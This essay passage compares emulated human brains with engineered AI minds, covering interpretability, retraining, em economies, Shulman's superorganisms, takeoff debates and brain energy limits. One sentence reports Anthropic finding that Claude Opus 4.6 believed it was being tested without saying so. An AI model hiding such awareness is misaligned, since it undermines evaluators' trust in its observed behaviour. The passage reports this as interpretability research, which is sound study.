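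Changing goals is risky for either kind of mind. In one of Sotala's examples, an emulation distressed by the deaths of its friends makes itself believe they are still alive, and afterwards it sees nothing to repair. Developers can change an engineered mind's goals by training it with different rewards, but they cannot be sure which goals it ends up with. For an emulation, the options would be simulated drugs or surgery, whose side effects are just as hard to predict.

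| Feature | Living brain | Engineered mind | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of basic parts | About 200 firings a second | About 2 billion cycles a second | Same chips, but possibly more calculation per thought |
| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second | Same |
| Making another worker | Two or three decades | Time to copy the files | Same |
| Backup and pausing | No | Yes | Yes |
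| Working memory | Four or five items | Much larger | Four or five items, unless someone finds a way to extend it |
| Merging what copies learn | Only by teaching | Routine in training, if the copies share the same weights | Unknown |
| New senses | Very limited | Through design or training | Would need connecting to the existing brain |
| Changed goals | Slowly, through experience | Through retraining, with imperfect control | Through simulated drugs or surgery, with unknown side effects |
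| New architecture | No | Yes, by training again from data | Would discard much of what the mind knows |

### Why a brain might resist editing

The argument that the lower rows of the table are lasting handicaps depends largely on how brains evolved. Natural selection generally keeps a mutation only if it is useful at the time. Evolution is therefore very unlikely to produce an improvement that needs five changes at once if none of them helps alone, whereas a programmer can plan all five. Yudkowsky argued that the human brain should therefore contain an immense number of small optimisations but have weaknesses in its overall design. Deliberate thought also came last, on top of older systems that had evolved without it.

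If this is right, the brain is like an old computer program that many people have patched and nobody has reorganised. Each part does several jobs and depends on the quirks of other parts, so a change that helps in one place causes trouble in another.

Sotala observed that engineers can deliberately build an AI that is easy to understand, and that it might even read its own design documents. An emulation would have none to read. The problem is worse if people learn to copy brains before they understand them, and being able to do so is supposed to be the main appeal of emulation. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* likened emulation to "stealing" a technology instead of designing it. Someone who copies a technology without understanding how it works would struggle to improve it.

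An emulation might still be editable. Bostrom thought it would be easy to add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or to make the existing ones fire more readily, and see what happened. These changes are crude, but nobody can try them as freely on a living brain.

Evolution has advantages too. Yudkowsky accepted that it had probably refined the brain's simpler parts more than any reasonably sized programming team could. A tidier design might be easier to modify but worse at thinking. Sotala also raised the possibility that intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. In that case, any sufficiently intelligent mind might have a tangled design, whether it evolved or was engineered.

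### Trained networks are tangled too

The contrast between a tangled brain and a tidy program made more sense when people expected to write an AI's thinking as code. A language model has readable source code, but the code mostly describes the network's layout and how to run and train it. The model's knowledge is stored in billions of weights, which nobody wrote and which have no design documents. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compare studying these networks to reverse-engineering a finished program, which means working backwards from machine instructions to code a person can read.

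Research of this kind is known as interpretability, and two leading teams have scaled back their goals for it. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that its priorities had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" by Google DeepMind's team. These decisions are only weak evidence that full understanding is too hard to achieve, because Lindsey gives practical reasons for Anthropic's change, including an increasing need to investigate bad behaviour by existing models. Some researchers still pursue the original goal, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends it by pointing to progress in finding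 simple circuits that accurately explain parts of a network's behaviour.

Researchers disagree sharply about how much they already understand. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts it at less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata is far more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata now thinks that a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was responding to a V shape found in both. Researchers had long believed that individual neurons in these networks often do several unrelated jobs, which would make them very hard to study one at a time, and this neuron was the most famous example.

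Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

Some experimental support followed in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced all but the most active neurons at each step, keeping about 8% of those in the parts of the model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at any moment, a person or an AI has a much better chance of following what they do.

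*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each step to stay within the same limit on added error. Within each of four model families, larger models needed more neurons, although these were a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The most capable models may therefore be the hardest to follow, even if every neuron in them makes sense. Knowing what each neuron does would also not be enough for a designer to work out which changes would make the whole network more intelligent.

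Researchers can also read some of a model's thoughts without tracing its neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description alone, so the description has to contain information about the state. With this method, Anthropic found cases in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

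Similar tools might work on an emulation. Its operators could record every simulated neuron, silence any of them and replay the same moment as often as they liked. Networks are probably still easier to understand, because they repeat a few simple mathematical operations, while a brain has many types of cell and chemical signal. But that is a difference of degree, and it gives engineered minds a much smaller advantage than they would have if they could read their own design documents, as Sotala imagines.

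### Starting again with a new architecture

Engineered minds may have a more lasting advantage because developers can replace a network's weights without understanding them. A company that thinks of a better architecture can write it as a program, fill it with random weights and train it on the stored text and tasks. The old weights may be useless in the new architecture, but this hardly matters, because the new network can learn from the same data.

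An emulation has no such data to go back to, because its makers copied the connections in someone's brain but not the decades of experience that shaped them. If they rearranged the brain's basic layout, much of the person's knowledge and character might be lost, with no recording from which to teach it again. An emulation would therefore have to keep most of its original wiring. Its useful changes would run out sooner, which means a higher β in the research equation, and its progress might reach a lower ceiling.

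Ordinary software can have a similar problem. Companies put off replacing large old programs because nobody remembers everything the programs do. A trained network can avoid this problem as long as its developers keep the training data.

The retraining argument is more specific than many arguments against human-like minds. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson considered how brain software would compete once it ran on the same hardware as other software. He replied to people who expected it to lose because it was biased, hard to understand and hard to modify that the reasons he had seen applied just as well to familiar kinds of software. In informal polls of his Twitter followers in 2017, only a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly to those familiar kinds. Most of the pessimism came from a belief that entirely new kinds would appear and win. Hanson did not think this was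 a good reason to single out human-like software, especially as a new kind would start with less past investment behind it. The retraining argument does single out emulations, because developers have a language model's training data but not the past of the person an emulation copies.

Each new architecture needs a full training run, which makes each round of self-improvement slow. An emulation might make many small changes in that time. Retraining also produces a successor rather than improving the existing model. Emulated engineers could build successors too, including engineered minds, so the argument limits what an emulation can turn itself into, not what it can invent. An engineered mind that cared about its own goals might be equally reluctant to hand over to a successor it could not check.

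A mind is easier to retrain if the data it learned from was stored, which could be true of some emulations and false of some engineered minds. Brain-inspired AI could share much of the brain's layout, learn from stored data and be as easy to retrain as a language model. But an engineered mind that learned on the job for years without keeping records would lack that data, just as an emulation lacks the data from its biological life. An emulation could also record everything it saw and heard from the day it was switched on, so that the missing data covered a shrinking part of its experience.

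### Could knowledge move to a new design?

AI developers can already pass knowledge between architectures through distillation. They give an old network many questions and train a new one to produce similar answers. The two networks can have completely different layouts because the new one learns from the old one's behaviour and does not need its weights.

Something similar might work for an emulation. Many copies could answer questions, solve problems and describe their memories while a new network learned to respond as they did. The amount of material may be manageable, since Bostrom mentions an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits of information. An emulation talking nonstop at 150 words a minute, with each word carrying ten bits, would take about 15 months to dictate that much. A thousand copies, each covering a different part, could do it in about 11 hours.

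This calculation is very generous, because people can't put everything they know into words and remember many things only when something reminds them. Recordings of the emulation at work would capture some of the skills it could not describe, but the new network might still imitate the person well on familiar questions and reason quite differently about unfamiliar ones. The network's design would also no longer be copied from a brain, so an emulation that closed the gap this way would have become an engineered mind that had learned from one person.

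The alternative is to translate the connections directly, by working out which ones hold a given memory or skill and rebuilding it in the new layout. Bostrom ruled out easy memory swapping only for first-generation emulations, and Hanson expected that people might find other ways to move the brain's software onto computers. But translating the connections would require a far better understanding of the brain than emulation requires.

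## Could emulated brains improve themselves as fast?

An emulation would find it hard to replace its own architecture, but it might not have to. Emulations could also progress by multiplying, running faster, copying only the best of themselves, and trimming their software so that the same computers can run more of them. None of this requires understanding how a brain thinks. Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman each argued that these methods would be enough to transform the world very quickly, though they disagreed about much of what would follow.

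### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) accepted the main objection to emulations, that people would understand brains too poorly to reorganise one beyond a limited set of tweaks. He assumed that people could still copy emulations and run them at different speeds, and worked out what would happen as a result.

Copying would change hiring first. A company that needs a thousand programmers could train one excellent programmer and make a thousand copies of her. Hanson expected most wages to go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people, a group about as select as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Since anyone could keep making copies until one more no longer paid for itself, wages would fall close to the cost of renting the hardware. Short-lived copies would do most of the work. Each would start fresh, often spend about an hour on a task, and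 then end or retire. Hanson thought this would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

Emulations could make the economy grow rapidly because factories could then produce workers as well as machines. Today a factory can make more machines but not more people to work them, so each extra machine is worth less than the last. If factories made computers to run emulations, labour and machinery could double together. The same would be true of any AI that could replace human workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts such a workforce first among three possible causes of growth about ten times as fast as today's, a jump like that of the Industrial Revolution. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so at ten times the growth rate it would double every year and a half.

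Hanson's own estimate was far higher, with the economy doubling every month. At that rate, it would be about 17 million times as large after two years. He based this partly on factories and machine shops, which already take only about one to three months to produce a quantity of machines like those they contain. He also noted that industry grew faster than farming, and farming faster than foraging. A similar speedup would put the next era's doubling time between a week and a month, though Hanson called this "only a weak clue".

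The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, wrote for Econlib (2016) that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month. In a longer Econlib review, he named some of the bottlenecks: zoning rules, scarce natural resources, and any essential job that emulations did badly, which people would have to do at their usual pace. Yudkowsky asked in a comment on the shorter post which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year.

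A later estimate falls between the two. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. At that rate, two years would bring two doublings instead of 24. Hanson's figure may be so much faster because a machine shop buys its steel, chips and electricity from suppliers, whose mines, chip plants and power stations would also have to double. He also cited 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days, but the other half are presumably harder to make.

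### More minds or better ones?

An economy of emulated brains could double every month without any emulation being cleverer than the person it was copied from. Hanson expected innovation to matter less in such an economy than it does today, because most growth would come from adding factories and workers. He also thought it was a myth that running minds faster would increase growth much.

But extra computers would speed up research. In the research equation, an amount of compute C runs C × A researchers. With C fixed, progress fades whenever β, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, is larger than λ, which reflects the benefit of extra researchers. If C itself keeps growing at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth too:

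growth rate of A = growth rate of C × λ / (β − λ)

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the multiplier is 1, so efficiency doubles as often as compute does. λ − β is −0.5, the same as in the slowest column of the earlier worked example, where the tenth doubling took seven and a half years. If factories doubled the supply of computers every month, the tenth doubling would take about a month, and so would every later one until there was nothing left to improve.

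Emulations could therefore improve quickly even if the feedback were too weak to cause runaway growth on its own. But engineered minds could use the same factories, so this would help emulations keep up in numbers but not close any gap in quality. Emulations would also age. Hanson expected them to become inflexible as they adapted to particular circumstances, and to lose out to younger ones after a few centuries of subjective experience. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through three centuries in under four months. Its operators would then have to go back to a younger copy and teach it what the older one had learned.

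### Could emulations start a sudden takeoff?

In the 2008 online debate, Hanson sketched the first years of emulation. Dozens of groups would try when an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first group to succeed would probably be no more than a year ahead, and its emulations might be very expensive to run. The group would try "multitudes of ways to cut corners", checking each time that the emulated person stayed sane. Hanson expected these shortcuts to cut costs by several factors of ten fairly easily, before further savings became hard to find. World economic growth would speed up and then settle at a new, faster rate.

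Shulman replied that the leading project would have a better use for its emulations than selling them. By the time an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire, a few thousand people must already have been making good progress. The project could now run millions of copies of its best engineers, and every saving they found would let the same computers run more of them. He put this as an equation:

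growth in s = h × e

Here s is the research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. As s rises, so does e. The right-hand side is C × A in different notation. Shulman concluded that a project with ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would get an immediate explosion.

The equation doesn't quite support that. Multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times as fast, but progress that would have faded still fades. Hardware matters more if we include human researchers, whose speed doesn't depend on e. While humans do most of the research, more efficient emulations hardly change the total. Once emulations do most of it, nearly every efficiency gain speeds up the search for the next one. A government could cause that shift almost overnight by handing over its server farms to run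 emulations.

Hanson objected that the leader would give up rental income whenever its emulated engineers did research, and that rivals could pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would pay less for its researchers than everyone else. Hanson's objection gives a reason to doubt that a lead would widen by itself, but it does not show that research would stay slow, since cheap researchers speed up the work of whoever rents them.

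Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's scenario was not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because emulations were "just people in silicon instead of carbon" doing more of the same at a higher speed. He also doubted the savings, arguing that anyone who could make an emulated brain a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would surely know enough to upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably copy far more detail than they needed. That seems right for the early savings, since engineers can leave out a detail and see whether the brain still works. But to make the brain cleverer, they have to find something worth adding, and two years later Shulman suggested looking for it by trial and error.

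### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He called such a group a superorganism. The argument runs as follows:

1. Operators start every short task with a fresh copy, saved when the emulation was at its best. On tasks of under an hour, this might multiply output severalfold.
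2. That gain comes only once, but experiments can build on each other. The operators teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. They make the next generation from the copies that do best and delete the rest to free the computers.
3. Some people would accept deletion, either because they regard a near-identical copy as a continuation of themselves or because they care more about a cause than about surviving, as some soldiers do. Operators can scan such people and use further experiments to strengthen the attitude.
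4. Copying drives wages down towards the rent on a computer. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one group outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford to run.
5. A country that banned the practice could quickly fall behind one that allowed it, so the ban would probably not last without some form of global control.

For the third step, Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. He noted that the survey did not ask about copies of one person that exist at the same time, which is the case that matters here.

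Self-improvement depends mostly on the second step. Suppose the copies take different courses of study, and their productivity afterwards follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. The best of a thousand copies would be about 32% above average, and the best of a million about 49%. Using a thousand times as many copies increases the gain by only about half, so many small rounds would achieve more than one enormous one. Each round could also be short, because at a thousand times human speed a year's course takes about nine hours, whereas a leading AI training run can take three months or more. This may be the best reason to think that emulations could keep up, at least until their operators had found the best ways to teach a human brain.

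Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but saw no reason for this to extend to whole civilisations. Shared values, he argued, are common within a body or a small team and much rarer across a nation. A group made of brief copies of one template would also innovate less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, and the best generalist may be worse at every job than the best specialist. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably reduce some other ability, such as mental agility. Contracts and property rights could also secure most of the gains from coordination. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would end when it could no longer earn enough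 to support itself.

Shulman had already questioned in 2008 whether copies would keep such bargains. He imagined an owner who wants to replace millions of copies of one programmer because the programming language they all specialise in has gone out of use. The copies might well turn to politics or violence to stay alive. But it makes little difference to the speed of improvement whether copies accept deletion as part of a superorganism or under a contract. Hanson's point about merging is a more serious objection, because it means the discoveries of many separate copies may never be combined in one mind.

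### Would other software win anyway?

Emulations might improve quickly and still lose to better-designed software. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson listed the usual reasons for expecting this: other software could lack human biases, remember more reliably, scale better, communicate more widely, be easier to understand and modify, and rest more directly on formal theories of learning and decision. He replied that familiar software has the same weaknesses that people complain of in brains, and that once both ran on the same hardware, the winner would depend on quality and past investment. Ordinary programs have been adapted to computers for decades, while human minds are well matched to language, companies, law and government.

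In Hanson's 2017 polls, most of the pessimism about human-like software came from people who expected entirely new kinds of software to appear. By the wording of Hanson's essay, none has appeared since, because he counted everything that people "write (or train)" as familiar. Neural networks were well known by then, and Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two months before the polls. But one of the polls compared brain software with "software like we write now". No one writes the information a language model contains, so a follower who voted for something new could fairly claim to have been right.

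Checking whether the complaints apply to language models is more useful than settling the label. Several do, including bias, unreliable memory and being hard to understand. Scale is different, because developers have made language models far more capable by training bigger networks on more data, which nobody can do to a finished brain.

Hanson's point about investment has also turned out weaker than it looked. Training on human writing gave language models much of the fit with human language and institutions that a new kind of software would be expected to lack at first. So his argument still works against people who expect brains to lose because they are messy, but not against those who expect brains to lose because they are hard to scale up.

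*The Age of Em* also gave emulations a long head start, assuming that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when they arrived. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and their answers of 5 to 10% implied centuries more work. The blogger Scott Alexander objected, in *Book Review* (2016), that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, while relying on a few enthusiasts to predict when emulation would arrive.

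Hanson's assumption that emulations would have a head start now looks doubtful. Language models already do demanding work in programming and mathematics, and nobody has emulated a human brain. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later passage in which Hanson allowed that the next jump in economic growth might come from emulations or from AI in "more alien forms". Without the head start, emulations would have to compete with engineered minds as soon as they existed.

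### Can anyone extend a copied brain?

Chalmers doubted that emulation was extendible, because a better scan produces the same person. Machine learning probably is extendible, because a better learning algorithm or a longer period of learning should produce a smarter machine. Chalmers allowed that studying emulations might show how thinking works, but concluded that emulation would need another method to supplement it.

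Shulman's experiments could be that method, because Chalmers counted artificial evolution as extendible and Shulman was in effect proposing artificial evolution that starts from a capable adult. But selection can only choose among variants that work, and most changes to a working brain make it worse. Shulman expected most changes to the software to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

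Some of the damage might be slow to appear. In 2008 Yudkowsky worried that emulations who "seemed nice at first" would all gradually go insane in the same way. High speed helps, because at a thousand times human speed the operators could watch a copy live through ten years in under four days. But the operators would still have to know what to look for, and a change in a copy's values might not show up in any test of how well it does its work.

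Such experiments also raise an ethical question. Hanson did not find it obviously unethical to try shortcuts on a willing emulation. But the volunteer consents before being copied, and if emulations can suffer, the damaged copy is the one that suffers.

### When does an edited emulation stop being human-derived?

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compared the brain to tangled "spaghetti code" but suggested that engineers could still improve it by trying variations, as evolution had done. Salamon also warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

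The person who started the forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* expected emulations to be modified almost at once. Engineers could make any simulated neuron fire when they liked, change how strongly it responded to chemical signals, and run billions of cheap experiments. Employers would want workers who concentrated harder, had fast links to other software and raised no awkward questions about their rights. In this view, they would therefore turn emulations into "neuromorphic" systems, brain-like but built for a purpose, and an economy of true emulations would never exist.

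Alexander reached a similar conclusion by considering smaller changes. He imagined stimulants that acted only on chosen parts of the brain, and a switch that let an employer control a worker's feelings of reward. If employers made full use of such tweaks, he thought the resulting economy would have almost no interesting difference from one with no people in it. Hanson expected less drastic changes. He thought the complexity of brains would protect the major human abilities, but that interest in things like art, sex and parenthood might weaken.

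Alexander was asking whether anything we value in a person would survive. The comparison with engineered minds depends instead on the working design. An emulation that wants only to draft contracts would be a horrible thing to make out of somebody, but it would still be a human-derived mind, because it would have the brain's layout and way of learning, and therefore the brain's limits. An emulation with a new layout and a new way of learning would no longer be human-derived, and one with an enlarged brain region falls somewhere in between. We should apply this test strictly, because if every emulation that improves a great deal stops counting as one, human-derived minds lose the comparison by definition.

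To keep pace while remaining human-derived, emulations would need many powerful changes that left the brain's basic layout alone, perhaps to teaching, brain chemistry or the size of particular regions. If brains are hard to edit, the useful changes soon run out. Easy editing would give the owners little reason to keep the brain's own design. There may be enough changes of the right kind, but Hanson assumed only a limited number of tweaks, and Shulman expected most experiments to fail.

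Emulated brains might also design the AI that replaces them. Salamon argued that a world with emulations would not be stable, because if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated ones can do it faster. Shulman had made much the same point to Hanson in 2008, asking whether someone who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies that each think a thousand times as fast as a person, could really fail to write a superhuman AI within a month.

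### Enhanced humans

People might also improve their brains without leaving their bodies. Chalmers mentions genetic changes, drugs, surgery, education, implants, and tools so closely tied to thinking that they become part of it. Enhanced people might discover better enhancements, creating a self-improvement loop. Chalmers doubts that this loop would go far while the brain kept a biological core, because living tissue limits how fast a mind can run and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think.

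The loop would also be extremely slow. A genetically enhanced child needs two or three decades to grow up and train before helping to design the next enhancement. If each generation took 25 years and brought a 10% gain, a century of work would bring a gain of about 46%. Drugs and implants can help adults, so those rounds could be shorter, but researchers would still have to test each one on living people and wait to see whether it did harm. Chalmers expected people would eventually replace the biological core or design wholly new systems. Someone who replaced it with an electronic copy would avoid the slow generations but have the same difficulties as any other emulation.

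## Is the human brain already close to the best design?

If no other design is much better than the brain's, an emulation loses little by keeping it. Engineered minds would then run out of useful changes at about the same level as emulations, however easily their developers could retrain them. People have argued that the brain is hard to beat because evolution has already refined it, it uses little energy, it learns from little data, and it can in principle understand anything.

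### Why has evolution not made people cleverer?

One answer is the principle Yudkowsky called Algernon's Law, after the mouse in *Flowers for Algernon* whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. *What is Algernon's Law?* quotes his wording: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". If a small genetic change made people much cleverer without drawbacks, its carriers would probably have had more children, and we would all have it by now. The writer Gwern, in *The Algernon Argument* (2010), used this reasoning to explain why most supposed intelligence-boosting drugs do so little.

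Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), turned the idea into a test, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, updated it. Anyone who proposes an improvement to human beings should explain why we have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of explanation:

- The trade-offs have changed. A bigger brain needs more food, which was often scarce for our ancestors but is now plentiful in rich countries.
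- Evolution could not have produced the improvement. Silicon chips in the brain might have been useful to a hunter, but mutations could probably never have produced them.
- The improvement serves our purposes but does not help us reproduce. Contraception is an obvious example.

If none of these applies, the improvement probably has a hidden cost. For example, Bostrom and colleagues are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

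Some improvements to an emulation would pass this test easily. A living brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in newborns. The baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which cannot be very wide in an animal that walks upright. More growth after birth would have meant a longer and riskier childhood. None of these limits applies to an emulation, so the fact that natural selection did not enlarge the brain further is no reason to think that enlarging an emulated one would be harmful. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people might get better at mathematics by giving up some of the brain area used for smell, navigation or planning movements, abilities that an emulation would have little need for if it only wrote software.

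It is less clear how much a bigger brain would help. Bostrom and colleagues give the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans as about 0.4, so size accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ability between people. Some of that 16% may reflect other causes, such as childhood nutrition.

The evolutionary argument does not apply to better teaching. Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* reports two psychologists' point that natural selection has shaped memory and attention but not calculus courses. Shulman's experiments with different ways of teaching copies could therefore produce large gains even if evolution had left nothing easy to improve in the brain itself.

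The evolutionary argument has much less force against engineered minds than against emulations, because it concerns small changes to a human brain and engineered minds do not start with one. Evolution can rarely make several changes at once, so it can get stuck with a poor design. Bostrom and colleagues give the appendix as a possible example. People might be healthier without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection cannot gradually shrink it away. If the brain is stuck in the same way, most small edits to an emulation will do harm, while a completely different design might be much better.

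### Could humans be near the minimum instead?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. On this view, we started one because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it. Intelligence rose slowly until it was just high enough for farming, writing and science, which then developed much faster than genes could change.

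Evolution has had little time to make us better at civilisation. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago, which is fewer than 500 generations.

Even with more time to evolve, human brains might not have become much better. They had reached roughly their present size long before farming began, which suggests that something was already limiting their growth. The extra food a larger brain needs and the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a larger head are plausible limits, and neither restricts a machine. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains.

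Living brains also have trouble packing more into the same space. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, the axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, may already be at or close to the physical limit of how thin it can be. Thinner axons would fit more wiring into the skull, but below a certain width the random opening of a single molecular channel can set off a false signal. A larger brain has more room, but its slow signals have to travel further. Chips also have limits on size and heat, but engineers can spread an artificial mind across thousands of chips connected by optical links.

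### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

A different argument starts from energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that the brain's energy use is not far above what physics allows for the work it does. His estimate goes roughly as follows:

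1. A bit stored with only the minimum energy is useless, because heat keeps flipping it at random. A reliable bit needs about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, some 50 times as much.
2. Each time a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse in effect multiplies it by a stored number. A brain does this with varying amounts of electric charge. To get the precision of an 8-bit number this way takes about 100,000 charged particles and roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
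3. A brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and each handles a signal about once every two seconds. That makes 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, which together need about 0.1 watts.
4. Sending the signals along the brain's wiring takes perhaps another watt.

The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. On Cannell's estimate, an ordinary computer doing the same work would need at least about a tenth to a twentieth of that energy. Yudkowsky had estimated that the energy could be cut about a millionfold. If Cannell was right, an AI that had just reached human level would have far less room to improve its hardware than Yudkowsky supposed.

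The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed the first two steps and the last. A reliable bit does take more energy to store, but a computer could in principle recover most of that energy when it erased the bit. It could also multiply digitally, which requires a minimum of less than 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

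| Assumption about one synaptic operation | Minimum energy in joules | Power for 10¹⁴ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| It erases one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0000003 watts |
| It multiplies two 8-bit numbers digitally (DaemonicSigil) | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000005 watts |
| It multiplies using amounts of charge (Cannell) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1 watts |
| The same, with wiring included (Cannell) | – | About 1 watt |

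By DaemonicSigil's figure, a 20-watt brain uses about four million times the minimum energy, which is close to Yudkowsky's claim. Most of the dispute is therefore about which kinds of computer to count. Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit they erase, and agreed he should say so more carefully. Computers that recover this energy may never be practical at room temperature, and very few people are working on them.

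Other critics thought he was wrong even about conventional machines. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for a serious technical review in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, was one of the four winners. Byrnes's *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) explains that today's chips send signals at about 500 millivolts because their transistors need that much to switch, although 0.7 millivolts would be enough for the wires. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires waste about half a million times more than they have to. Byrnes knew of several ways to build switches that would work at much lower voltages, some of which researchers had shown in the laboratory, but he did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

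Another prize-winning entry compared Cannell's supposed minimum energy for wiring with the energy lost in a commercially available cable. The cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while Cannell's minimum was about 10. The cable is thicker than the wires on a chip, but a real law of physics would apply to both. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had become much more sceptical of it and that Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

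Two physicists had already doubted that the brain comes anywhere near Landauer's minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than such a simple message needs. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert makes a similar point about the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its axon. Cannell answered this kind of objection by saying that a synapse not only passes on a bit but also stores a connection strength and adjusts it during learning. That is a fair reply about synapses, but it does not explain why the axon uses so much energy.

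The brain is probably an impressive machine for 20 watts and nowhere near the limits of physics.

### Why energy efficiency does not limit intelligence

Even if Cannell's figures were right, they would limit only how much thinking a machine can do per watt, and an AI need not run on the brain's 20 watts. In the discussion of the prize, Byrnes imagined an AI that matched a person but used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, well below the minimum wage in the United States. Byrnes added that someone who could grow brain tissue in vats could make brains much larger than a person could carry around, with far better cooling, and connect them to robots by radio. Such brains would be no more efficient than ours but might be much more intelligent.

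Cannell replied that energy would still limit the number of AIs. The world's entire power output, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only about 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. Energy efficiency therefore matters a good deal for how quickly AI could take over the economy's work, and for robots that carry their own batteries. But 250 million AIs doing research without tiring would still far outnumber today's human researchers.

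Better chips are also only one source of progress. Training compute grows roughly fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues attribute to better chips (about 1.5-fold) and higher spending (2.5-fold). Multiplying this by the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms gives a total of about 11-fold a year. If chips stopped improving and the other two trends continued, the total would still be 7.5-fold, though spending cannot grow at that rate for long.

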